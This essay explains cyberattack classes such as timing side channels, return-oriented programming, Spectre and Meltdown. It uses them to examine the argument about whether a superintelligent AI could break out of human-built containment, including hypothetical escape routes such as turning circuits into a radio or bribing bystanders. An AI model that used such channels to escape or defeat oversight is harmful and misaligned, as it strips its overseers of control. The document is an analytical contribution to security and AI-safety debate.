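# New classes of cyberattack and the argument that a superhuman hacker would find attacks nobody foresaw

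## What an attack class is and why a new one matters

An attack class is a family of attacks on computer systems that share one mechanism and break the same assumption. In a buffer overflow, for example, an attacker takes control of a program by supplying more input than the programmer left room for, and this has worked on many unrelated programs. Occasionally researchers find an attack that relies on something designers had not considered, such as how long a secret calculation takes (1996), how pieces of the victim's own code can be assembled into a hostile program (2007), or the work a processor does ahead of time on a guess and then discards (2018). Such a discovery can show that systems everyone had reason to consider secure were vulnerable all along.

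Writers on AI risk disagree about what these discoveries imply for an attacker much more intelligent than any human. The terms they use come from ordinary computer security, and a program of a few lines is enough to illustrate them.

### A program that checks a password

The program compares a typed password with a stored one. It first checks their lengths and refuses access if they differ. Then it compares them character by character, refusing access at the first mismatch and granting it if it reaches the end. The logic is correct, since it accepts the right password and rejects every other string.

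The trouble is how long it takes. MITRE's *CWE-208*, an entry in the public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, describes the attack on almost exactly this program. The attacker first tries strings of various lengths. A string of the right length takes slightly longer to fail, because the program now starts comparing characters. Next the attacker varies the first character. The correct one also takes slightly longer, because the program moves on to the second character before it refuses, and so on down the string. An eight-character password drawn from the 95 printable characters on a keyboard is one of about 6.6 quadrillion possibilities. Found one character at a time, it falls within 8 × 95 = 760 guesses, and MITRE's own estimate is "a few hundred". (Real measurements are noisy, so an attacker has to repeat each guess and average the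 times. That raises the cost a good deal, but the cost still grows with the length of the password and not exponentially.)

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone break one of a system's security rules. In the password program, the rule is that nobody gets in without knowing the password, and the vulnerability is the early exit from the loop. NIST's *vulnerability* page, from the glossary of the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen official definitions, most of which describe a weakness that someone could exploit. An *exploit* is the input or procedure that uses a vulnerability, in this case the series of timed guesses. The response time is a *side channel*, an unintended signal through which a system reveals secret data. NIST's *side channel* entry also mentions memory use, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions. Power consumption can reveal data because every change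 of voltage inside a chip moves a small electric charge, and which voltages change depends on the data.

Whether a program counts as secure depends on what its author assumes about the attacker. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a guide for people who write internet standards, Rescorla and Korver (2003) define a *threat model* as a description of the capabilities they assume an attacker has. It identifies which threats matter and explicitly rules others out of scope. They limit the scope because "nearly every security system is vulnerable to a sufficiently dedicated and resourceful attacker." In their standard model for the internet, they assume an attacker who has almost total control of the network and can read, delete and forge messages, but they also assume that nobody has broken into the computers at either end.

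Suppose the programmer who wrote the password check assumed an attacker could only submit strings and read a yes-or-no answer. The program is secure against that attacker, but the same code fails if the attacker can also time its responses.

The *attack surface* is the set of points at which an attacker can affect or observe a system. NIST's *attack surface* entry describes them as points on the boundary where someone can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For the password check, these include the input field, the answer, the timing of the answer, and any other route to the stored password, such as a backup copy. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing versions of a system by counting these opportunities for attack instead of bugs, reasoning that a more exposed system is a more likely target. Such a count can include only channels the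 person counting knows about, so it would have omitted timing before anyone thought of timing a password check. But removing a connection prevents every attack that needs it, including those nobody has thought of.

A short fix is to have the loop check every character, even after it finds a mismatch, and have the program answer only at the end. This still exposes the password's length, so MITRE recommends storing and comparing hashes, which are scrambled digests that have the same length for every password.

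### The layers of a computer

The repaired program makes a new assumption, that the same number of steps always takes the same time. Reading the code cannot show whether this is true, because the time also depends on the layers beneath the program. The first is the operating system, which divides memory, files and devices among the running programs. Beneath that is the processor, which carries out instructions one after another, or appears to. At the bottom are the circuits, where transistors switch voltages on and off.

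People who work on one layer rely on a simplified description of the layer below, called an *abstraction*, which leaves out details such as time, power use and electrical disturbance. The most important abstraction for a programmer is the instruction set, which lists the instructions a processor accepts and the result each must produce. The omissions are deliberate, since nobody could write a password check while keeping track of every transistor. Because the instruction set doesn't specify the circuitry, one program runs on many different chips, and chip designers can make the next model faster without anyone having to rewrite the software.

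In *Hints for Computer System Design*, a collection of advice from a designer at Xerox's research laboratory in Palo Alto, Lampson (1983) describes the interface between two programs as the set of assumptions each programmer must make about the other program, and adds that these assumptions are often wrong. Lampson also observes that programmers rely on each operation taking a reasonable amount of time, but that what counts as reasonable is usually not written down. Time was therefore missing from the descriptions for reasons unrelated to attackers.

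*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives a small example of how a processor can leak information through behavior that its instruction set doesn't specify. A simple processor takes one clock cycle to divide by 0 or 1, and 32 cycles for any other division. The instruction set specifies only the result of the division. If a program divides by a secret number, its running time reveals whether the secret is one of those two numbers. On a processor without this shortcut, the same program's running time would reveal nothing about the secret.

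Manufacturers do not publish enough detail for programmers to rule out such effects. A future chip can also introduce a new one that makes existing programs leak, while still fully meeting its specification. Better hardware cannot solve the whole problem. Reineke points out that a program leaks on any reasonable processor if it waits one second when a secret bit is set and a hundred seconds when it is not.

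Secrets can also leak between layers without the attacker timing anything. Lampson describes a real password check in Tenex, an early time-sharing operating system. Tenex compared passwords one character at a time, much like the program above, and waited three seconds after each wrong password to slow down guessing. It also divided memory into blocks called pages, and whenever an operation tried to use a page that did not exist, Tenex reported this to the user's program. An attacker could place a guess so that its first character was the last one on a page and the next page did not exist. Tenex reported a bad password if that character was wrong, but if it was right, Tenex tried to read the second character and reported the missing page instead. The attacker then shifted the guess by one position and started on the second character.

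Tenex characters had 128 possible values, so the trick took about 64 tries per character, or 64*n* for a password of *n* characters. Blind guessing took about 128ⁿ/2. For an eight-character password, the trick needed about 512 tries, compared with roughly 36 quadrillion for blind guessing. With the three-second delay, that is less than half an hour compared with more than three billion years.

Each feature of Tenex was sensible on its own. According to Lampson, the designers missed the bug because the interface for a request to the operating system was more complicated than it seemed, since a request could also result in a report about a missing page. Making every answer take equally long would not have helped, because the leak did not depend on timing.

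### One flaw, a variant and a new class

Most security work concerns single flaws. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing, part of a public vulnerability database, includes one in the OpenTelemetry collector, a program that gathers monitoring data from other software. An add-on to the collector checked secret access tokens with an ordinary comparison whose duration depended on the input. An attacker with network access to it could have worked out the token by timing repeated attempts, then fed false data into the system. The developers switched to a constant-time comparison in version 0.107.0, which fixed the flaw for anyone who installed the update.

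The mistake continued after that. GCVE's *Observable Timing Discrepancy* page lists 401 recorded vulnerabilities of this type. MITRE's examples include a router that stopped checking at the first wrong character, a smartphone operating system, and a file server whose response time showed whether a username existed. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* distinguishes a *weakness*, the general condition, from a *vulnerability*, a specific flaw in a specific product. A patch removes the vulnerability from one product, but programmers can still introduce the same weakness in others.

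A variant reuses a known mechanism in a new place or gets past a defence built against it. Some software for encrypted web connections used to skip an integrity check when a message's padding was malformed. Badly padded messages therefore failed sooner, and the time difference helped attackers recover the encrypted text. Developers responded by running the check every time. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenny Paterson, of Royal Holloway, University of London, showed that the time the check took still varied measurably, and used this to revive an attack that many had considered fixed. They called their version Lucky Thirteen. The idea was familiar, and defenders already knew what kind of remedy to look for.

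The buffer overflow shows how one mechanism can be used to attack many programs. A buffer is a fixed stretch of memory that a program reserves for data. *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit*, Aleph One's 1996 article in the hacker magazine *Phrack*, gives the example of a program that copies 256 bytes into a 16-byte buffer without checking the length. The extra bytes overwrite the neighbouring memory, including the return address, which records where the processor should continue once the current function finishes. When the function ends, the processor jumps to whatever address is now there. An attacker who supplies those bytes can choose the destination, which can be the buffer itself, filled in advance with the attacker's own instructions. The attack works because the input can reach the return address and the processor cannot distinguish an address the program saved from one that arrived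 with the input. Aleph One listed the mail program sendmail and several other Unix tools as recent cases, and each had to be patched separately.

By 1996, leaving out the length check was a recognised programming error. A new class of attack is worse for defenders because the code it exploits may contain nothing that programmers yet consider an error. Before anyone considered timing, a reviewer could have read the password check line by line and correctly concluded that it met its threat model. Once the threat model includes timing, that review no longer shows that the check is secure, and the same is true for every other program, in any language, that stops comparing at the first mismatch. With speculative execution, as Reineke notes, a program can leak data on which its own logic never depends. No single patch can fix a whole class of flaws like these. Many separate teams have to recheck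 code they had considered finished, and if the cause is in the processor, they may be unable to remove it themselves.

The line between a variant and a new class is partly a matter of judgement. MITRE files timing differences under a broader heading, "Observable Discrepancy", and places a narrower entry about flawed comparison logic beneath them. (MITRE also uses "class" and "variant" as technical terms for how abstractly an entry describes a weakness.) The Tenex trick and the stopwatch attack both break the assumption that a caller learns only yes or no, but by different mechanisms. They are two classes under the definition used here, which considers both the broken assumption and the mechanism, but would be one class if attacks were sorted by broken assumption alone. Any count of how often new classes appear depends on such choices.

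### The dispute over a much smarter attacker

Some writers on AI risk argue that human researchers have repeatedly found channels that designers left out of their threat models, and that a far more intelligent attacker would find many more. They conclude that nobody could safely rely on a human-built system to withstand such an attacker (the *unknown-channels argument*). Others reply that an attacker of any intelligence can act only through a system's physical inputs and outputs, and that engineers can remove many of these and set firm limits on what passes through the rest (the *bounded-surface reply*).

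## The argument that a smarter attacker finds channels nobody modelled

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, supplied much of the vocabulary for the unknown-channels argument. Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI more intelligent than humans, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their own minds, and so can't predict sharply what it can and can't do. The usual reason is that the agent is smarter than they are. Anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue, just by making those moves. (There are other routes. A program that searches a part of the problem humans handle badly can surprise them while being less competent overall.)

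Whether people can contain an agent in this sense depends on where it acts. A novice can't predict a strong chess program's moves, but knows that it won't knock over the pieces. Humans can play tic-tac-toe perfectly because the game is so small, so a superhuman opponent can do no better than draw. This holds only while the opponent has no moves outside the game. If it could turn some of its transistors into a radio, as once happened by accident in a circuit designed by an evolutionary algorithm, it might get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch the human player.

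In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent also knows facts that people don't. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house could understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. But they would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because nobody yet knew the physics that explains why it works.

The attacks described so far resemble the river water more than the air conditioner. The designers of Tenex didn't think of placing a password guess across the edge of a memory page, but they would have understood the trick as soon as someone described it, because it relied only on facts about their own system. Such cases are good evidence that attackers find what designers overlook, but much weaker evidence for attacks that designers couldn't recognise even from a description. The unknown-channels argument doesn't need attacks of that second kind,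 because an overlooked channel is enough to break a system.

### Rich domains

A domain is *rich*, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that its space of options is too large and irregular for people to find all the best strategies, and its known rules don't let people easily set absolute limits on what can happen or what an agent can achieve.

Chess as a set of abstract rules meets the first condition much better than the second. Nobody can list all the good strategies, but a bishop that starts on a white square can never reach a black one, however skilled the player is. The dispute over computer security is mostly about the second condition. Someone who gives the bounded-surface reply can agree that a superhuman attacker would use strategies humans can't imagine and still hold that some outcomes are impossible.

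*Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an entry on Arbital, the reference website that also defines uncontainability, extends the idea to nearly everything outside pure mathematics. For example, a player in a real-world chess match can annoy the opponent, bribe them with candy, drug them, switch pieces while they look away, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. Because "almost all" is vague, the entry says people should give at least a 1/3 probability that a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of a "Zermelo-Fraenkel provability Oracle". Such an Oracle is roughly a machine that can only report whether a mathematical statement has a proof in standard set theory.

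The 1/3 is stipulated to make the claim precise and isn't based on data or calculation. It leaves a probability of up to two-thirds that people could contain such a system. The reason given is that most things in the real world are entangled with many others. But Arbital also notes that entanglement isn't always enough. A pebble thrown on Earth exerts a gravitational pull on the moon, yet this doesn't seem to give even a very capable AI any usable control over the moon. An attacker needs an influence it can steer, and many physical influences are far too weak or too scrambled for that.

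### Defending against one's own assumptions

The practical side of the argument appears in two dialogues about computer security. The first, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Yudkowsky, 2017), begins with arithmetic. A system that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Random inputs arriving at a billion per second would need around 10²²⁹¹ seconds to hit one, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. But an attacker who understands the system may be able to construct such an input directly. Years of trouble-free running are therefore almost no evidence about how the system would fare against someone looking for a way in.

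Yudkowsky then distinguishes two ways of defending a system. "Ordinary paranoia" means imagining attacks and blocking each one. The deeper skill is to defend against mistakes in one's own reasoning about why the system is safe. For example, an ordinarily paranoid programmer who worries that someone will read a file of users' passwords hides it in a protected part of the disk, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. Hiding seven keys in seven places would add little, because an attacker who has found the file and the first key can probably read the whole disk. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password. Nobody can feasibly compute a strong password from its hash, so the system's safety no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

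The donotreply.com case is a less technical example of the same point. Companies sent automated email from made-up addresses at that domain, assuming any replies would go nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and received the replies, including bounced messages that contained bank account statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A clever engineer might have foreseen this, but one who refused to direct replies to an address the company didn't control would have been safe without having to foresee it.

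As practice, Yudkowsky suggests writing down the factual assumptions behind a claim of safety. "Nobody can guess the password" becomes two statements: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (as hard to guess as 50 coin flips), and no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. If both hold, blind guessing succeeds less than one time in a thousand. But the password check that leaks information through its timing can satisfy both statements and still let an attacker in. The list doesn't cover what a failed guess reveals, and its author would have to think of timing to add that. The exercise is therefore better at exposing doubtful assumptions that someone has half-noticed than at finding ones nobody has noticed. Removing an assumption from the design, as hashing does, works better.

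Security is still possible under this argument. Yudkowsky wants a primary line of defence that is "supposed to just work", and grants that if a system has no ways to misbehave, the attacker's intelligence is irrelevant, since "it's not an arm-wrestling contest." The second dialogue, Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), is about how hard such a defence is to build. Every part exposed to an attacker is a liability, and so is everything it interacts with. OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, does less than a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because its developers couldn't review that much code with the same care. Yudkowsky expects the first try to fail when a system is new and complicated and has to withstand intelligent attack.

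A reader who had taken a computer security course objected that most software is insecure because most organisations don't even practise ordinary paranoia. If so, many past break-ins are evidence of neglect rather than of what an attacker could do to a system that competent people had built carefully.

### Attacks that look harmless in every layer

Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI risk, argues that even careful people might miss an attack that works across several layers of a computer, because it need not look like an attack within any one of them. Ruthenis's example is a computer with no network connection that leaks data through the noise of its hard drive. Neither running the drive in an odd pattern nor placing a microphone near a machine with no loudspeaker looks much like an attack by itself, so someone who checks the software and the hardware separately may find nothing wrong.

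*Acoustic Data Exfiltration from Speakerless Air-Gapped Computers via Covert Hard-Drive Noise ('DiskFiltration')* (Guri, Solewicz and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated a leak of this kind. Earlier research had shown that malware could transmit data as sound through a computer's speakers, and secure sites could respond by banning speakers and microphones. DiskFiltration uses the noise of the hard drive instead. This supports Ruthenis's point, but the attack only gets data out, and it has demanding requirements: malware already on the computer and a receiver that can pick up the sound. A strictly enforced ban on microphones would stop it, even if whoever wrote the ban was thinking only of loudspeakers.

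Ian Klatzco suspects that an advanced AI will be able to exploit physical side channels "until we completely solve physics", though the online comment asks physicists and biologists for corrections. In Klatzco's view, even if programmers eliminated memory errors and proved that their code met its specification, the boundary between silicon and the rest of the world would almost always leak, and people could still be deceived. The point about deception seems right, because deceiving a person requires no unknown physics and no chip design prevents it.

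The claim about physics is more doubtful. Timing, power use and sound were well understood long before anyone used them to steal secrets from computers. Designers had not thought to look for leaks there, so a complete theory of physics would not by itself have prevented the attacks.

The essay *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* gives a more general reason to expect leaks. A hacker works with what a system is really made of, regardless of how it is described. "Permission" is part of the description of a computer, but the hardware has only circuits that go one way or another. Unintended routes must therefore exist "unless carefully engineered away". That qualification is important, because the absence of "permission" from the circuits shows that something has to enforce it, but not whether a particular design succeeds.

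### The argument as six premises

Put together, these texts suggest an argument with six premises:

1. Defenders reason about systems through abstractions.
2. Every abstraction leaves out some real behaviour.
3. Attackers can exploit some of that behaviour.
4. People have kept finding such behaviour late, after others had come to rely on the systems.
5. A smarter attacker would find more of it, and sooner.
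6. It could do so against the particular system that matters.

The claim that abstractions leave things out is the only part of the argument that is true by definition. No evidence could count against it, but it can't show that anything left out is dangerous. A processor's instruction set, for example, omits the colour of the computer's case, which is of no use to an attacker.

The rest are claims of fact. Defenders almost certainly rely on abstractions, since avoiding them would mean checking a whole computer against its complete physics. The password check and Tenex show that some of the behaviour these abstractions omit is exploitable. Whether this is true of any other system is unknown until someone looks. A contributor to *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, an online debate, objects that people in computer security give credit for a proposed failure only once somebody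 demonstrates it. That standard is fair for claims that a specific system is broken, but it is too strict for deciding how much to trust a system, because every class of attack was undemonstrated until someone discovered it.

The claim about late discoveries is historical. It would look weaker if people had stopped finding new classes of attack even as more of them searched, or if the surprises had come mainly from systems nobody had examined carefully.

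The argument depends mostly on the prediction that smarter attackers would find channels nobody modelled. The kilobyte example shows that directed search beats chance, but human attackers already search in a directed way, so it doesn't show how much additional intelligence would help. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* reports that AI has become dramatically better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities within months, and that it is also getting better at patching them. This is evidence that capability matters, but it is weaker evidence about unknown channels, because an AI can find thousands of flaws that all belong to known classes. If much more capable systems kept finding only familiar kinds of flaw, that would count against the prediction.

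Whether the attacker could succeed against a particular target has to be judged case by case. Some attacks on memory chips require precise knowledge of the target's hardware, so an attack that works on one machine may not work on another. A target that gives the attacker no usable connection, or too little information to work out an attack, would be evidence against the premise that the attacker could succeed.

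### From expecting surprises to ruling out safety

The weak conclusion is that defenders should expect attacks they didn't foresee. The historical record is almost enough to support this by itself, and a smarter attacker makes it more pressing. This conclusion justifies building smaller systems, relying on fewer assumptions and adding a second line of defence.

Ruthenis concludes that, from a hacker's point of view, it is "near straight-up impossible" for anyone short of a superintelligence to build a system of any real complexity that would withstand a superintelligent attack. The six premises don't establish this, because they imply only that *some* omitted behaviour is exploitable. For the conclusion to follow, *every* complex system must contain behaviour that the attacker can find, reach and use to break the rule that matters, and the builders must be unable to remove or limit that behaviour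 without first knowing what it is.

Complexity makes this extra premise more plausible. Suppose each part of a system has a 1% chance of containing a fatal oversight, independently of the others. With ten parts, the chance of at least one is about 10%. With a thousand parts, it is above 99.99%. But the parts of real systems aren't independent. One mistaken belief about processors can make all of them vulnerable, and one change of programming language can remove the same kind of flaw from all of them. The calculation also counts only oversights that the attacker can reach, and the two sides disagree about what the attacker can reach.

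Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a broader case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where computer security is one part of a contest between humanity and superintelligent AI. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* call trying to counter, contain or keep up with such AIs "a dicey affair", which is a weaker claim than saying containment is impossible. *AI safety mindset*, a related page, adds that an AI should not be an adversary if its developers get everything right, but calls this a large "if".

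Even a hacker who could break into any computer might not be able to destroy humanity. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis wrote in 2026 that current AI methods can lead to "unboundedly superhuman hacking". Ruthenis thought the result could be a global disaster, though it would probably be milder, and that it would not be "literally world-ending".

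## Three attack classes that broke accepted assumptions

The unknown-channels argument needs cases where many competent people relied on a system, had a definite reason to think it was safe, and were wrong, because a toy password check and one early operating system are not strong enough evidence. Timing attacks on encryption, return-oriented programming and attacks on speculative execution are among the best-documented cases.

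### Timing attacks

By the mid-1990s cryptographers knew that a program's running time could reveal something about its secrets, but they didn't expect it to reveal much. According to Kocher (1996), *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, the usual intuition was that an attacker might learn how many of a key's bits are 1. That would barely help, because someone who knows that exactly 128 bits of a 256-bit key are 1 still has about 2²⁵² keys to try. Kocher, a cryptography consultant, showed that timings could reveal the entire key. A mailing-list post, *Announce* (1995), had already released a draft of the attack to warn that existing products were at risk.

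The attack applies to RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two common methods of public-key cryptography. Both calculate yˣ mod n, the remainder when a number y raised to a secret power x is divided by n. An eavesdropper can learn y and n but not x. x is too large for a program to multiply by y that many times, so programs use a shortcut called square-and-multiply. The program starts with 1 and goes through the bits of x from left to right. If a bit is 1, it multiplies the running result by y, and if the bit is 0, it skips this step. Either way, it squares the result before moving to the next bit.

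For example, 13 is 1101 in binary. The first 1 gives y, which the program squares to get y². The second 1 gives y³, which it squares to get y⁶. The 0 leaves y⁶ unchanged, and squaring gives y¹². The last 1 gives y¹³, and the program stops.

Each 1 bit in x requires an extra multiplication, so the total time depends on how many 1s there are. People expected this leak. But a multiplication also takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others, and an attacker who knows y can calculate which numbers are involved. Suppose the attacker already knows the first few bits of x. For each message they have timed, they can repeat the calculation up to that point on their own computer and predict how long the next multiplication would take. If the victim tends to be slower on the messages where that multiplication would be slow, the victim is probably doing it, which means the next bit is 1. Otherwise,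 the bit is probably 0. The attacker then uses the same timings to find the bit after that.

Kocher turned this into a test based on variance, which measures how widely numbers are spread around their average. If the key has w bits, the total time is T = e + t₁ + t₂ + … + t_w, where each t is the time for one step of the loop and e covers measurement error and other overhead. The attacker guesses the first b bits, predicts the time for those b steps, and subtracts the prediction from every measured total. If all the guesses are right, their times cancel out, and the variance of what remains is Var(e) + (w − b)Var(t).

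Now suppose only the first c guesses are right. Only c steps cancel, so w − c real step times remain. The attacker has also subtracted b − c wrong predictions, which are effectively random numbers unrelated to the real times. Subtracting an unrelated random number adds its variance, so the remaining variance is

Var(e) + (w + b − 2c)Var(t).

(Kocher's paper prints w − b + 2c at this point. That is a slip, since the next formula in the paper implies the version above.)

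For a ten-bit key with Var(t) = 4 and Var(e) = 1, in squared microseconds, an attacker who knows the first three bits has a remaining variance of 1 + 7 × 4 = 29. A correct guess for the fourth bit lowers it to 1 + 6 × 4 = 25, while an incorrect one raises it to 1 + (10 + 4 − 6) × 4 = 33. If the attacker continues after a wrong guess, the variance rises to 37 at the fifth bit whichever value they guess. When neither guess lowers the variance, the attacker can tell that an earlier bit was wrong and go back to it.

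An attacker has to estimate the variances from a limited number of timings, so the test sometimes gives the wrong answer. Kocher tried it on RSAREF, a cryptography toolkit, running on a 120-MHz Pentium. One multiplication took 1,167.8 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of about 12. A full calculation with a 256-bit key took around 0.42 seconds and varied by only 235 microseconds. RSAREF processes two key bits per step, and Kocher predicted that 250 timings would be enough to tell a correct step from an incorrect one 84% of the time. In the experiment, the test was right in 2,168 of 2,450 comparisons, or 88.5%. (The setup Kocher describes, 20 groups of timings at 127 positions, should give 2,540 comparisons, which would make the success rate 85.4%, closer to the prediction.) These rates are for single steps, not for recovering a complete key, but the odds improve as more of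 the key becomes known.

Kocher warned that the obvious defence, making every calculation take the same time, is difficult and slow. Compilers and memory caches introduce timing variations the programmer didn't write, and every operation has to take as long as the slowest one. Random delays are a poor substitute, because an attacker can average them out. If an attack needs 1,000 timings when the natural variation is 10 milliseconds, adding delays that vary by a full second raises the number to about 10 million, which Kocher didn't consider an adequate margin.

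Kocher recommended *blinding* instead. The program multiplies the message by a secret random number before the calculation and corrects the result afterwards. An attacker can still time the calculation, but no longer knows which numbers the program is multiplying and so can't predict how long the multiplications will take. Blinding adds only a few multiplications. The average time still reveals the approximate number of 1 bits, and Kocher noted that blinding doesn't provably prevent every timing attack.

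In 2003 Brumley and Boneh, in *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*, used another machine on the same local network to extract the private key from a web server running OpenSSL, a very widely used encryption library. According to Brumley and Boneh (2005), people had believed that a busy server's other work would hide the timing signal, and that shortcuts in common versions of RSA made those versions immune. Brumley noted in announcing the attack that Mozilla's encryption library was safe because it used blinding. That defence had been public for seven years, so the 2003 attack is better evidence that developers underestimated a known class of attack than that attackers had found another new one. Lucky Thirteen, ten years later, was a further variant.

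### Return-oriented programming

A classic buffer overflow makes the processor run instructions supplied by the attacker. By the mid-2000s, defenders could prevent this by making each region of memory either writable or executable, but never both, a rule called W⊕X ("write xor execute"). Input from outside has to go into writable memory, so the processor won't run it. OpenBSD and a patch for Linux enforced the rule, AMD and Intel added hardware support, and Microsoft included it in Windows XP Service Pack 2.

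Attackers could still jump to code that was already there. They usually targeted libc, the standard library that nearly every Unix program loads, which contains functions for tasks such as starting another program. Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, gives two reasons defenders still thought W⊕X was worth having. An attacker could call one library function after another but apparently couldn't write loops or make decisions, and the library's maintainers could remove the functions attackers found most useful. If both points had been true, W⊕X would have left attackers considerably weaker.

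Shacham's attack uses fragments of two or three instructions instead of whole functions. When a function finishes, its return instruction takes the next address from the stack, the area of memory that holds return addresses, and jumps to it. An attacker who can overflow a buffer on the stack can often write a series of addresses there. If the first address points to the last two instructions before a return in libc, the processor runs those two instructions, reaches the return, and jumps to the next address the attacker wrote. That address points to another fragment that ends in a return, and the process repeats.

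To add two numbers, for instance, the attacker could use one fragment to load the first number from the stack, another to load the second, and a third to add them. The attacker writes the numbers on the stack between the fragments' addresses. The attacker supplies only this list of addresses and numbers, which never runs as instructions and which W⊕X treats as ordinary data.

Many of the fragments contained instructions that the compiler had not generated. On x86 processors, the type in most PCs, instructions vary in length and have nothing to separate them, so a processor that starts reading one byte late may decode a different series of valid instructions. Shacham compares this to English printed without spaces, where a reader can find "dress" inside "address". Removing library functions doesn't reliably get rid of such fragments, because they can occur in the middle of almost any code.

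Shacham's search program examined the 1,189,501 bytes of executable code in one version of libc in 1.6 seconds and found thousands of usable instruction sequences. Shacham combined a small number of these into *gadgets*, each of which performs one operation, such as storing a value or comparing two numbers. The gadget for conditional jumps was the most complicated. An ordinary program can use the result of a comparison to choose the next instruction, but Shacham's attack has to use it to change the stack pointer, which marks the current position on the stack and determines which sequence runs next. The gadget turns the result into either zero or a fixed distance and adds that to the stack pointer, so the attack either continues or skips ahead.

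With conditional jumps, the collection of gadgets was Turing-complete, so it could express any computation an ordinary computer can carry out, given enough memory. Shacham also used the gadgets to build a program that opened a command shell. The attacker still needs a vulnerability that lets them control the stack, and they gain no more authority than the victim program has. But once they control the stack, W⊕X no longer limits what they can compute.

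Shacham conjectured that any sufficiently large body of x86 code would contain enough fragments, but the direct evidence came from a single library. The problem might also have been mostly a quirk of x86, since processors with fixed-length, aligned instructions have no hidden instructions. A fuller paper, *Return-Oriented Programming*, removed much of that doubt by reporting that the technique also worked on SPARC, a very different processor.

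Defending against return-oriented programming without fixing the original overflow proved difficult. Shacham discusses a scheme that removes the hidden x86 instructions by making all instructions start at regular boundaries. But a program protected this way can't call libraries that haven't been compiled for the scheme, and the fragments the compiler intended might still be enough for an attack. Checks for suspicious return instructions can also be evaded. *Escape From Return-Oriented Programming* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2010) showed how to mount the attack on x86 without return instructions.

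### Spectre and Meltdown

Fetching a value from a computer's main memory can take several hundred clock cycles. If a program needs that value to decide what to do next, a simple processor has to wait. Modern processors instead use speculative execution. They save a checkpoint, guess which path the program will take based on past behaviour, and continue along it. When the value arrives, they check the guess. If it was right, they have saved time, and if it was wrong, they restore the checkpoint and take the other path.

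*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) explains that people had assumed a processor's wrong guesses didn't matter for security, because the processor undoes their results. But the processor restores only what its instruction set describes, such as the contents of its registers. It doesn't restore the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Data in the cache takes measurably less time to read, so anyone who can time a read can tell whether that data was used recently.

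Suppose a program holds a list of 16 numbers and lets an outsider ask it to process the one at a given position. It first checks that the position is inside the list. It then reads the number there and uses it to select one of 256 entries in a second table. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) points out that no legitimate run of such a program ever reads outside the list. It also notes that safety checks usually pass, so guessing that they will pass is normally a good bet. The attack goes as follows:

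1. The attacker asks for several valid positions, and the processor's branch predictor adapts to a check that always passes.
2. The attacker clears both the length of the list and the second table from the cache, for example by reading a lot of other data.
3. The attacker asks for a position far beyond the end of the list, chosen so that it lands on a secret byte. Suppose the secret is 84.
4. The processor has to wait for the length of the list. Meanwhile it guesses that the check will pass, reads the secret, and then reads entry 84 of the second table, which puts that entry in the cache.
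5. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards the secret and everything it calculated from it, but entry 84 stays in the cache.
6. The attacker times a read of all 256 entries. Entry 84 is the fast one, so the secret is 84.

(If the attacker can't read the second table directly, there are less direct ways of finding out which entry is in the cache.)

Kocher and colleagues used unoptimised code to read about 10 kilobytes of memory per second on a Surface Pro 3, a Microsoft tablet. They confirmed the problem on Intel and AMD processors and on several ARM-based phone chips. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that could read private memory from the browser process it ran in. Google's Chrome browser already made its clock less precise to discourage timing attacks, so the researchers ran a second thread that did nothing but count and used it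 as a clock.

A second version of Spectre works even if the victim contains no suitable bounds check. Programs often jump to an address they look up in memory, and processors predict these destinations too. An attacker's program can train the predictor so that the victim speculatively jumps to a fragment of its own code that leaks data. The use of such fragments, called gadgets, comes from return-oriented programming, but here "correctly-written software is vulnerable". In later slides, Kocher compared speculation to a fault attack, in which someone disturbs a chip's power or clock to make it execute a program wrongly, except that with speculation the processor makes the errors by itself.

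*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) described a related attack that was simpler and much faster, and that worked even if the operating system had no bugs. To save time, operating systems kept the memory of the kernel, their most privileged part, in every program's address space and relied on the processor to block access. The affected Intel processors did block it, but only after later instructions could have used the forbidden value and left a trace in the cache. An ordinary program could use these traces to read kernel memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second, and through it could usually read everything else in the machine's memory.

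Lipp and colleagues found that an existing defence, KAISER, largely stopped Meltdown. According to *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020), KAISER was designed to prevent a different leak, which revealed where the kernel was located in memory. It takes almost all of the kernel out of each program's address space, so Meltdown has very little to read. This supports the bounded-surface reply, because removing a connection largely stopped an attack that KAISER's designers weren't trying to stop. Operating systems had put the kernel there to make switching between programs and the kernel faster, so removing it makes switching slower.

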